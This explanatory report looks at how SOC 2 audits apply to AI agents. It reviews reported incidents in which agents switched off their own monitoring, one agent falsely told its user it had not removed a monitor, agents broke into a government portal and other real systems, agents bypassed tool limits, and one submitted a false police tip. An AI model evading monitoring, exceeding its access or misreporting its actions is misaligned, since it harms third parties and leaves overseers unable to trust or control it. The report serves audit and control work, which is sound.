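Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In another statement, quoted by The Decoder, Amazon said only that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

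The two accounts overlap more than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon does not deny that an AI tool was involved, and in both accounts the role was too broad, which bears on CC6.3. Amazon also lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards, which bears on CC8.1.

Gizmodo and Amazon disagree about whether the agent made a difference. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that an agent made it. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To settle the question, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and agents cause disruptions when they do similar work with similar access.

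### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two internal coding jobs in which agents had weakened their monitoring systems. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first to 3 October. The agent was repairing a testing system and had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the history of Slack, a workplace chat service. It took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team.

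In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent that was moving a program removed its monitoring to match a reference version. The agent then told the user it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

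The failure is most relevant to CC7.2, because the company lost part of its ability to detect anomalies. Removing a monitor is also a software change, so CC8.1 applies if the program is part of the system being examined. An auditor would want to know why the agents' accounts could alter the monitoring, and whether anything those accounts couldn't alter would have warned OpenAI that the alerts had stopped.

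OpenAI is making it harder for models to disable monitoring and is developing tests of whether they tend to evade it. It says the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then decided that a routine instruction allowed them not to. A better-worded instruction might have prevented the first case, but the person writing it probably couldn't have foreseen that a remark about Slack messages would affect security alerts.

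### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

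The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way to regain access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was more cautious, saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

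OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, so this agent came from OpenAI's research, not a customer's production system. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September and offered to brief its security staff. The agency began fixing and hardening the portal, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

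Among the SOC 2 criteria, CC6.1 is relevant to what OpenAI let the agent reach and CC7.2 to how long the breach went unnoticed. The portal's own weakness would come under CC6.6, on threats from outside, if Services Australia were the company being examined. (Nothing suggests that it had any reason to commission a SOC 2 report.)

SOC 2 is awkward to apply to this kind of harm because a company makes most of its commitments to customers, and Services Australia was not a customer. An agent happened to visit its website. A company's requirements can include obeying the law, so a breach of someone else's system could still count as an incident under CC7.3. But an auditor who considers only harm to customers' data could easily miss it.

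### Claude on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour by its Claude models. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In others, it bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, or evaded limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

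One form was for tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 left the name and contact fields empty and wrote that it had seen someone matching a description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The Philadelphia police received this false tip on 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October.

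*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases are relevant to CC6.1 because the agents could reach and act on systems their tasks didn't require. Claude's evasion of the fetch tool's limits is the most relevant to an auditor because Claude found a way past a technical limit, whereas Lemkin's agent ignored an instruction.

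Anthropic had already reported worse incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during four cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same partner had built all four evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models ran without the safeguards used on released versions, which is standard for such tests.

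In this case, the instruction authorised an attack, but only on a simulated target. The misconfigured network meant that Claude could attack a real one. The misconfiguration is relevant to CC6.1, and also to CC7.1 because the company should look for configuration errors that create new weaknesses.

### How long did it take to notice?

The Replit deletion came to light quickly because a person was using the database. The incidents that broke nothing took much longer.

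| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When those affected heard | Delay before they heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | More than two months later | 7 October | 81 days |
| Fourth Claude cybersecurity incident | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | Six to eight months |

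In the Medicare case, faster detection could have saved at most 54 of the 83 days. The other 29 passed after OpenAI had documented the breach but before it emailed Services Australia. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A company that spends heavily on monitoring its agents can still handle notification poorly, and notification is part of incident response under CC7.4.

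An organisation attacked by an AI agent may notice the attack before the organisation running the agent does. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) confirms that the access came from OpenAI's testing. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

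Anthropic initially missed one of its own incidents because its search left out some relevant transcripts, a problem an auditor would recognise as an incomplete population. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. An AI agent had searched for the transcripts to include, but it missed a set from evaluations that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

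Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. An ordinary company could use this method if it keeps its agents' transcripts, because few people are needed to read the results, but the method relies on the reviewing model to recognise misconduct by models much like itself.

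Because of these delays, a SOC 2 report can miss an incident that happened during the period it covers. Suppose an examination covers the year to 30 June and the auditor signs the report on 1 August. If an agent does something harmful on 19 June and the company doesn't find out until 12 August, neither management nor the auditor could have mentioned it in the report.

### Too much access, or instructions misread?

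Amazon's explanation of the Kiro case supports one reading of all these incidents, that they are ordinary failures of access control. Companies have known for decades to separate development from production, limit powerful roles, require a second person for risky changes and keep test systems off the internet. On this reading, an agent with too much access is dangerous in the same way as a badly written script or a tired engineer, and companies need to apply the controls they already have.

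A competing explanation is that agents fail differently from people, by treating a narrow instruction as broad authority or by continuing towards a goal when a person would stop and ask. An employee who couldn't find a figure on medical spending would normally report that it wasn't public. If this explanation is right, access that is reasonable for an employee may be too broad for an agent, even if nobody made a mistake setting it up.

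The cases can be sorted by whether tighter access would have prevented the incident, and whether a competent employee with the same access and instructions would have done the same thing. The answers below are judgements, and the companies involved might dispute some of them.

| Incident | Would tighter access have prevented it? | Would a competent employee have done it? | Better reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
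| Replit | Yes | Probably not during a freeze | Mostly excess access, with an instruction ignored |
| Amazon | Yes | Possibly, by mistake | Excess access |
| OpenAI, alerts switched off | Yes, if the account couldn't change alerts | Very unlikely | Misread authority |
| OpenAI, monitor removed | Perhaps not, since the monitor was part of the program | Only by oversight | Misread authority |
| Medicare portal | Yes, if the agent could reach only approved sites | Very unlikely | Misread authority |
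| Claude on websites | In most cases | Unlikely | Misread authority |
| Claude's cybersecurity evaluations | Yes | Perhaps, if she believed it was a simulation | Mostly excess access |

The remedies mostly support the first reading. In nearly every case, a familiar kind of control would have prevented the harm, and most of the fixes the companies announced were controls of that kind. This is partly hindsight, though, because after almost any incident someone can name a control that would have stopped it. Even Amazon, which is very experienced at running live systems, added mandatory peer review only after its incident.

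The second reading explains the causes better. Excess access explains why an agent could switch off security alerts, but not why it connected them with a remark about Slack messages. The agent at Bashi AI that was told only to research and report also went beyond its instructions when it merged two changes. Engineers have long switched off noisy alerts and ignored freezes too, so the difference between agents and people may be one of degree.

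The misconfiguration may not fully explain the simulation cases. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

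The two readings have much the same implications for what access a company should grant. A company might reasonably let trusted engineers keep broad rights because they know when not to use them. It can't justify an agent's broad rights that way without evidence that the agent holds back in similar situations. The hardest case is the agent that removed a monitor while moving a program, because it needed to edit the program to do its job. There the company needs a check that the agent can't edit, such as a deployment system that blocks the release of any program without its monitor.

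### How common are such incidents?

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these six cases. They became public because a user complained online, employees talked to a newspaper, or a developer searched its records and published what it found. A company whose agent copied the wrong file may not have searched its records, and has little reason to announce the mistake if it finds it. As a result, developers that search thoroughly can look worse than companies that don't search.

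Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and four in a wider search of 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which Claude had no chance to attack anything. Neither rate applies to an agent that maintains a customer database. All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner and involved the same kind of misconfiguration, so they are closer to one failed control than to four independent failures.

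The cases are also weak evidence of how agents compare with people. To compare them, a company would need to know how many privileged actions agents and people had each taken, how risky those actions were and how often they went wrong. A count of incidents covers only how often actions went wrong, and it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

### Did the companies have SOC 2 reports?

AWS very probably had a SOC 2 report when Cost Explorer failed, since METR's system description from August 2025 includes a yearly review of AWS's report. That report may not have covered Cost Explorer in the affected region, which was in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised SOC 2 reports on their commercial services, but those reports may exclude research agents and test environments, as METR's excludes its developer sandboxes. It is unclear whether Replit had a SOC 2 report in July 2025.

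Even where a company had a SOC 2 report, these accounts don't show whether an auditor had tested the control that failed. The AWS role might have been outside the audit's scope, or in scope but not sampled. It might also have been set up correctly when the auditor checked it and misconfigured later.

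## What can a customer conclude from a SOC 2 report about a supplier's agents?

A customer can conclude very little about a supplier's agents from a clean opinion alone. The opinion covers the controls that management described, and it's possible that none of them apply to agents. KPMG's *Reimagining Controls Assurance with AI* (2026) reviewed more than 180 assurance reports of several kinds, including SOC 2, and found that companies haven't added controls over AI in proportion to their use of it. KPMG sells assurance on AI, so it has an interest in this finding.

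Dana's company promised a bank a year of session records. Grace, who vets the bank's suppliers, has the company's Type 2 report for the year to 30 June 2026. She wants to know whether an agent could delete the bank's records and whether anyone would notice.

### Looking for the agent

Grace should start with the system description. Management will probably mention an agent that customers use, such as an assistant that answers questions about their accounts. It may well leave out an agent that only the engineers use, such as the one that cleans up the database at night. If the description mentions no agents, Grace can't tell whether the company has none, left them out or deployed them after 30 June.

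A customer can check whether the system boundaries in the report include the production database. If they do, the controls on accounts that can alter it should apply to an agent's account too. She should also read the exclusions and search the report for "service account", "automation" and the names of AI companies.

Next she should compare the wording of each control with the auditor's test. Four entries might look like this:

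| Control | Auditor's test | Result | What Grace learns about agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations removes an employee's access within one business day of departure | Compared dates for 25 leavers | Two exceptions | Almost nothing, because agents aren't on the list of leavers |
| The database owner reviews all accounts, including service accounts, every quarter | Inspected two reviews | No exceptions | The owner probably considered the agent's account, if it was on the list |
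| An engineer other than the author approves each software change | Inspected 25 changes | No exceptions | People approved changes to the agent's code, but perhaps not the changes it makes to records |
| The database gateway rejects deletions of records less than a year old | Inspected the setting and its history, and attempted a forbidden deletion | No exceptions | The agent couldn't delete recent records through the gateway |

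The last entry answers most of her first question, although it doesn't mention agents. She would still want to know whether an agent can reach the database without going through the gateway. The exceptions in the first entry might also matter, because an agent running on a former employee's login would have kept its access as long as the login stayed open.

If Grace reads the report in December, it doesn't cover the previous five months. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. No auditor examines the letter. Grace should ask whether management considered new agents and new models, since the person who wrote the letter may have thought only of offices and data centres.

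The report may also list duties for the bank, called complementary user entity controls. For an agent, these might include deciding which bank staff can give it instructions, limiting what it can reach in the bank's own systems, and choosing how long to keep records. If the bank never chose a retention period, the deletion could be partly the bank's fault. Forvis Mazars' *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026) states that financial regulators expect these controls to operate in practice and someone to fix the exceptions, so Grace can't simply file the report.

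### The chain from the bank to the cloud host

The bank has a contract only with the software company, but the model provider and the cloud host also affect what the agent does.

| What could go wrong | Who can prevent it | Where Grace might find evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A former bank employee still gives the agent instructions | The bank | The bank's own records |
| The agent has permission to delete recent records | The software company | The software company's SOC 2 report |
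| A new model version interprets an old instruction differently | The model provider, which makes the change, and the software company, which can pin a version or test the new one | Often nowhere |
| Nobody kept the text that the model received and produced | The software company and perhaps the model provider | The software company's report, if its logging control covers agents |
| A thief takes a disk from the data centre | The cloud host | The cloud host's SOC 2 report |

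A SOC 2 report may not cover the model provider's controls. If management treats the provider as an ordinary vendor, as METR appears to do with OpenAI, the description needn't list the provider's controls that the company relies on. If management names the provider as a subservice organization instead, it will probably use the carve-out method, which excludes the provider's controls from the auditor's examination.

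Grace could ask for the provider's own SOC 2 report. The software company may have a copy, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from sharing the report with the bank. Even if she gets a copy, she will find that the auditor judged the provider's changes against the provider's own commitments, not the software company's needs. A new model version could pass all the provider's approvals and still make Dana's agent choose a different cut-off.

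Logs can disappear in the same way. Suppose the provider deletes customers' requests after 30 days, as promised, and the software company keeps no copy. If the bank discovers the loss of its records in the sixth week, nobody can recover what the agent had read before it acted. The two auditors could both have found no exceptions, because the provider deleted the requests on schedule and the software company never promised to keep them.

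Criterion CC9.2 should prevent such gaps. It requires a company to assess and manage "risks associated with vendors and business partners", whether or not management calls the provider a subservice organization. Its points of focus include setting out each side's responsibilities, reassessing suppliers periodically, making someone responsible for them and having a way to deal with problems. The AICPA doesn't require the company to collect a SOC 2 report from every supplier. Under CC9.2, the auditor tests how the company manages the provider, not the provider's own controls.

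A common control is to read each important supplier's SOC 2 report once a year, as METR does with AWS's. An annual review is reasonable for a data centre's locks but weak for a model, which can change several times between reviews. A company that reviews its suppliers every January would have missed the week's notice Anthropic gave in August of the new default in Claude Code. The software company could do better by assigning someone to read the provider's notices, pinning the model version and keeping its own copy of requests and responses. Its auditor could test all three from the company's records.

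### Questions for the supplier

Grace could resolve most of her doubts with eight questions:

1. Which agents can read or change our data, and are they all inside the system that your report describes?
2. Did the list of accounts you gave your auditor include the agents' accounts?
3. What can each agent do without a person's approval, and what enforces the limit?
4. Who is responsible for each agent, and how quickly can that person stop it?
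5. Which models do the agents use, and what do you test before the version changes?
6. What do you record of each agent's actions, how long do you keep it, and who can delete it?
7. Has an agent exceeded its authority since the report period began, and how would you know?
8. What do you expect us to do to keep the agents under control?

No auditor has tested the answers, so Grace should ask for evidence of the most important ones, such as a log entry of the gateway rejecting a deletion. She could also ask the company to put the answers in the contract. If the company makes the same promise to many customers, that promise could affect what the auditor tests next year.

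### Checking the auditors

All this assumes the auditor did the tests. US accounting firms that perform these examinations undergo peer review, in which outside accountants check some of the firm's work, usually every three years. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted peer reviewers to problems with SOC 2 work, particularly at firms that handle many examinations through outside compliance platforms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), by the AICPA's technical director for peer review, describes the main risk as examinations with "identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes, and testing procedures". The AICPA considers such work "nonconforming", meaning it doesn't follow professional standards in all material respects.

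Running the same tests at every client is an especially serious problem with agents. One client may have no agents while another has 50 with access to production, and an auditor who tests only 25 departed employees at each will miss the difference.

The AICPA told peer reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A copied file can look good until someone compares it with another. Reviewers should also ask how the audit firm uses compliance platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If they see signs of trouble, they may select several examinations, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier years' reports. A firm with nonconforming work is more likely to get a poor peer review report, and may have to change its quality procedures or pay an outsider to review completed examinations.

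The AICPA's staff also planned, from 1 June 2026, to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose which examinations to inspect. This outreach is sometimes confused with "enhanced oversight", a separate programme dating from the mid-2010s in which a specialist checks the peer reviewer's conclusion about an examination. These measures should help, but slowly, because a firm that passed its review in early 2026 may not have another until 2029.

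Commercial ties between auditors and compliance platforms are also a concern, because a platform may refer clients to an auditor, who then has a reason to please the platform. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that these ties can raise "significant threats" to compliance with the profession's code of conduct. Practitioners in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* add that people could question an auditor's independence if she agrees to an unrealistic deadline, or if the platform promises clients a favourable result. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) interprets the AICPA as saying that a report is valuable only if the auditor independently decides its scope, timing, evidence and conclusions.

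### The Delve controversy

Delve is a start-up that sells software to speed up compliance work, including preparation for SOC 2. In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of its clients, writing as DeepDelver, accused it of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the platform supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened, that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that the auditors then signed them. DeepDelver also said a public page listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work.

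IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a leaked spreadsheet of client reports in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard language, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports had identical auditor conclusions, with the same word missing from one sentence.

Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it doesn't issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions. It also said that its pre-filled documents are templates for customers to edit, that some of the templates came from the auditors, and that similar wording is normal because companies use the same standards.

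This is a fair answer to part of the evidence. Auditors normally use standard wording for their opinions, so a shared missing word proves only that they copied from the same template. Identical results are harder to explain. If the conclusions in the leaked reports include the opinions themselves, none of the 259 companies received a qualification of its own. In KPMG's review, 15 per cent of reports had qualified opinions. KPMG's clients are a different group, but even with a rate of only 2 per cent, the chance of 259 independent examinations without a qualification would be:

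0.98^259 ≈ 0.005

An honest platform could improve those odds by holding clients back until they were ready. But Delve's own account places a draft report before the auditors' independent testing. That would be normal if the draft contained only management's description and controls, but a serious breach if it already contained test results, as DeepDelver alleges.

Delve changed its tone about two weeks after its first reply. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve had grown too quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He said it was removing auditors that didn't meet its standards, offering free re-audits and halting any automation that interacts with audit work. He still called the accusations a smear campaign and said an attacker had bought the product under false pretences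 and stolen company data, but he confirmed that the leaked spreadsheet was Delve's.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described as "parting ways". According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, several clients announced they were moving to rival platforms. None of these accounts reports a finding of fraud by a court or regulator, so the central accusation remains unproven.

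The clients had responsibilities too. DeepDelver admits that their own employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. Management signs the assertion in a SOC 2 report, so it can't blame the platform for a control it knew was missing.

It is unclear how common such problems are. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says that practices like those alleged are probably not the norm, but that there is no way to tell. RISCPoint's August 2026 press release, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment*, compared the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron failed. RISCPoint works in the compliance business and could gain customers if rivals lost their reputations, so its warning is an interested party's opinion, not evidence that a collapse is coming.

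Grace can check the auditor herself by looking up its state licence and its latest peer review report. IANS suggests asking whether the auditor has a business relationship with the compliance platform, how many clients it audits a year, and what it sees at each stage of the work. If several of the bank's suppliers use the same auditor, she can also compare their reports, as a peer reviewer would. It is normal for the lists of criteria to match, but identical tests and sample sizes at a payroll company and a video service would be a good reason to call the auditor.

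### When AI does the auditing

Companies and auditors increasingly use AI to collect evidence and test controls. Petual says more than 50 public companies use its AI software for work under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on controls over financial reporting (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools*). Going Concern, an accounting news site, reported in April 2026 that KPMG plans to hand routine audit testing to AI.

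The time savings so far seem modest. KPMG reports that testing time fell by about 15 to 18 per cent on some engagements, which it presumably chose because they went well. On one of these engagements, its auditors used software to extract key details from a large number of change tickets. KPMG also uses AI to score how well a company has written its controls, but treats the score as "decision support and not a conclusion".

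Even a fairly unreliable AI tool could catch far more bad changes than a random sample if it read every change, and that could matter more than the time it saves. For the agent that made 3,600 changes, six of them unauthorised, a random sample of 25 would probably have missed all six. If a tool read every change and its ticket, caught 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the good ones, it would flag about 41 changes on average, including five or six bad ones. A person could check all 41 in an afternoon.

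But this calculation assumes that the tool makes its mistakes independently. If the tool treats "please sort out Mrs Okafor's account" as permission to change anything, it may miss every bad change that followed a vague ticket. The agent may have made those changes because it read the tickets the same way, so an auditor could take the tool's agreement with the agent as confirmation that the changes were authorized when both had made the same mistake.

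Kashyap (2026) raises the problem in the title of an opinion article, *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?* At worst, an agent changes the records, a compliance platform's AI collects the evidence, the auditor's AI tests it and the bank's AI summarises the report for Grace. Everyone involved might assume that somebody else had looked at the database.

An AI tool also can't test changes that are missing from the file it receives, just as Anthropic's first search couldn't find an incident in transcripts it didn't cover. The auditor still has to check that the population of changes is complete. She should also treat the text in tickets as untrusted, since whoever wrote it could include instructions meant to influence the tool.

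To find out how much she can rely on the tool, she can add several kinds of violations to a copy of the data and count how many it catches, much as a company can test its approvers with planted requests. The result applies only to that version of the tool, so she would have to repeat the test after an upgrade. She should also check some of the changes the tool passed against the original records, because the planted violations include only the kinds of mistakes she thought of.

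## Do the criteria need to name AI agents?

The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017 and don't mention AI agents. Accountants and security specialists disagree about whether that matters. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new guidance on AI and, separately, announced a new form of assurance for AI systems.

### The case for technology-neutral criteria

Baker Tilly points out that SOC 2 specifies the results a company must achieve, not how to achieve them. On this view, a company can bring AI under the existing criteria by adapting its controls. It can limit who may retrain a model, log errors in its output and plan how to respond if someone tampers with it. If the report covers processing integrity, the auditor can also consider controls on the model's inputs and outputs. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* likewise calls SOC 2 "technology-agnostic" and says auditors routinely apply it to AI-enabled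 systems.

The wording of the criteria supports the view that they don't need to name AI agents. The AICPA's definition of authorization includes programs, and CC8.1 covers changes to production whether a person or an agent makes them. The bank loses the same two million session records in either case. In nearly all the incidents at Replit, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, a familiar kind of control would have prevented the harm.

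Criteria that name a technology can also become outdated. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) lists technologies that companies now depend on, such as continuous deployment and infrastructure defined in code, and predicts that they will create pressure to change the criteria. But companies already get SOC 2 reports on systems built this way. METR's controls on its infrastructure files, for example, needed no separate criterion.

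A criterion about agents would also need a definition of "agent", which is hard to write. Suppose Dana's company replaces its database agent with a nightly script that gets an age limit for session records from a language model, then deletes every record older than that. Most definitions would exclude the script because its steps are fixed, even though the model sets the limit that causes the bank's records to be deleted. A company that wanted to avoid the criterion could rebuild its agents this way, or call them "automation".

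### The case for naming agents

In an August 2026 note, the Cloud Security Alliance argued that the criteria do need to name AI agents, because without explicit expectations for them, auditors improvise and customers can't compare the resulting reports.

The agent that made six unauthorised changes among 3,600 shows how this could happen. An auditor who samples 25 changes will probably report no exceptions, while one who uses software to match every change will report five. The attestation standards allow both methods, so what Grace reads about the agent depends on which auditor the company hired. If management never mentioned the agent and the auditor never asked, she would read nothing about it.

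KPMG's review of assurance reports suggests that companies don't always adapt their controls, even though the criteria allow it. Even a careful adaptation can overlook agents' privileged actions. Baker Tilly's guidance concentrates on training data, bias and the reliability of outputs, which are the main concerns with a model that answers questions. A company could follow most of it without checking whose login its database agent uses.

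A criterion that names AI agents can make management and the auditor consider them, but it wouldn't specify how many changes the auditor should inspect.

The first side is right that the criteria cover agents, and the second has better evidence about what companies do. The remaining disagreement is about how the AICPA should prompt companies and auditors to apply the criteria to agents.

### What the AICPA proposed in October 2026

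The AICPA published its draft of new trust services criteria on 28 October 2026. According to its news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the AICPA aims to make accountants' reports more relevant, usable and valuable. According to Umesh, it would combine overlapping concepts, drop criteria that are no longer needed, add requirements in areas that need more attention and make the wording more consistent. In *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast announcement, KPMG expected a move to criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3.

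The AI material that Umesh describes is in new points of focus, so companies wouldn't have to address each item. The table lists the seven subjects, with an example of how each might apply to an agent and the existing criteria that seem closest. The examples and matches are illustrations, not the AICPA's wording.

| Subject of the new points of focus | How it might apply to an agent | Closest existing criteria |
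| --- | --- | --- |
| AI governance | Someone decides which agents may work in production and who is responsible for them | CC1.3, CC1.5 |
| Model monitoring | Staff notice that the agent exceeds its authority more often after a model upgrade | CC4.1, CC7.2 |
| Prompt manipulation | A customer's email contains a hidden instruction to raise a credit limit | CC6.6, CC7.2 |
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false examples in the data used to train a model | CC6.1, CC8.1 |
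| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | A customer learns that an agent wrote the answer to a complaint | CC2.3 |
| Management of training data | The company keeps the bank's records out of a training set | CC6.1, and the confidentiality criteria if they are in scope |
| Automated decisions | The agent decides by itself that two accounts are duplicates and merges them | CC3.2, CC8.1 |

Several of these subjects concern models more than privileged actions. Prompt manipulation and data poisoning are real dangers, but neither was the reported cause of any of the six cases described earlier. Most of those cases involved excess access or misread instructions. The points on governance and automated decisions could cover both of these problems if the AICPA has written them broadly enough.

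Press accounts don't settle what the draft would change about accounts that belong to software, privileged access, logging or the approval of an agent's actions. Umesh mentions none of them. Because the AICPA is rewriting and merging criteria, even a small change of wording could matter. Three passages are worth comparing with the current text:

- Under CC6.1, a company identifies and authenticates "persons, infrastructure, and software". A tidier sentence about "users" might lose the software, and agents with it.
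- CC8.1 lists "data" among the things whose changes a company must authorise and approve. Without that word, it would be harder to argue that an agent's corrections to customer records are changes.
- A point of focus under CC7.2 mentions "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel". An agent isn't personnel. "Authorized accounts" would cover both Ana and her agent without naming any technology.

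The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group will take comments until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies could adopt them earlier.

Customers may wait much longer than that to see the effect. The audit year at Dana's company ends on 30 June. If each engagement starts with the audit year, the first that must use the new criteria will cover July 2028 to June 2029, and Grace might receive the report in August 2029, almost three years after the draft appeared. The company could shorten the wait by adopting the criteria early.

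The 2017 criteria remain in force until the AICPA approves the new text. In August, Tevora advised companies not to rebuild their controls around predictions. That advice mostly still applies now that there is a draft, because the AICPA may revise the draft. Tevora also suggested that companies list their AI tools and the customer data that enters them, which would be useful whatever the AICPA decides.

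### Would companies have to disclose their agents?

Separate criteria govern management's description of the system. The current ones date from 2018, with guidance revised in 2022. O'Bannon reports that the AICPA proposed an update in November 2026. It is unclear from press accounts whether the update would require companies to disclose their AI agents.

Grace can argue for disclosure under the current description criteria. Management has to describe the main components of the system, including its software, and an agent that maintains the production database is software. In a Type 2 report, management also describes significant changes during the period, and letting an agent delete customers' records for the first time seems significant. But management has a lot of discretion, and could name the database and its monitoring tool while treating the agent as a detail of how the engineers work.

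Accountants are aware of the question. KPMG's webcast was to cover when a company's use of AI is relevant to a SOC examination and how it affects the system description.

A disclosure requirement could help customers more than several new points of focus would. Description criteria are binding, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description meets them. The disclosure could also be short:

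> "An AI agent can delete session records more than a year old from the production database without a person's approval. The database gateway rejects other deletions."

Grace would learn from these two sentences that the agent exists, what it can do and which control to look for in the auditor's tests. She would still need the tests to find out whether the gateway worked.

If agents change too often to list, managers could describe classes of agents instead, such as "agents that can alter customer records", and state the limits on each class. These descriptions should be of little help to attackers, because a SOC 2 report goes only to a restricted group of readers and the two sentences above don't reveal how to get past the gateway.

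### What AIUC-1 tests

Companies that want evidence about an agent sooner can also use AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that they say provides the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

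The assurance product that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 is in a pilot phase, and its full launch should come in early 2027, according to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) is therefore premature in saying that the two organisations have "launched" the product.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is the most useful independent account of the standard, which AIUC launched in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. It covers risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. I.S. Partners says the accountability domain concerns whether companies can oversee and audit what their AI does. Fieldguide (2026), which holds the certificate, lists "operational boundaries" among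 the areas covered.

The main addition to SOC 2 is that testers try to make the agent misbehave. For the agent that corrects customer records, a SOC 2 auditor might check that the database gateway rejects forbidden commands and that staff read the alerts. An adversarial tester might send the agent a customer email with a hidden instruction to raise a credit limit, then see whether the agent obeys. A review of the company's access list would not show whether it does.

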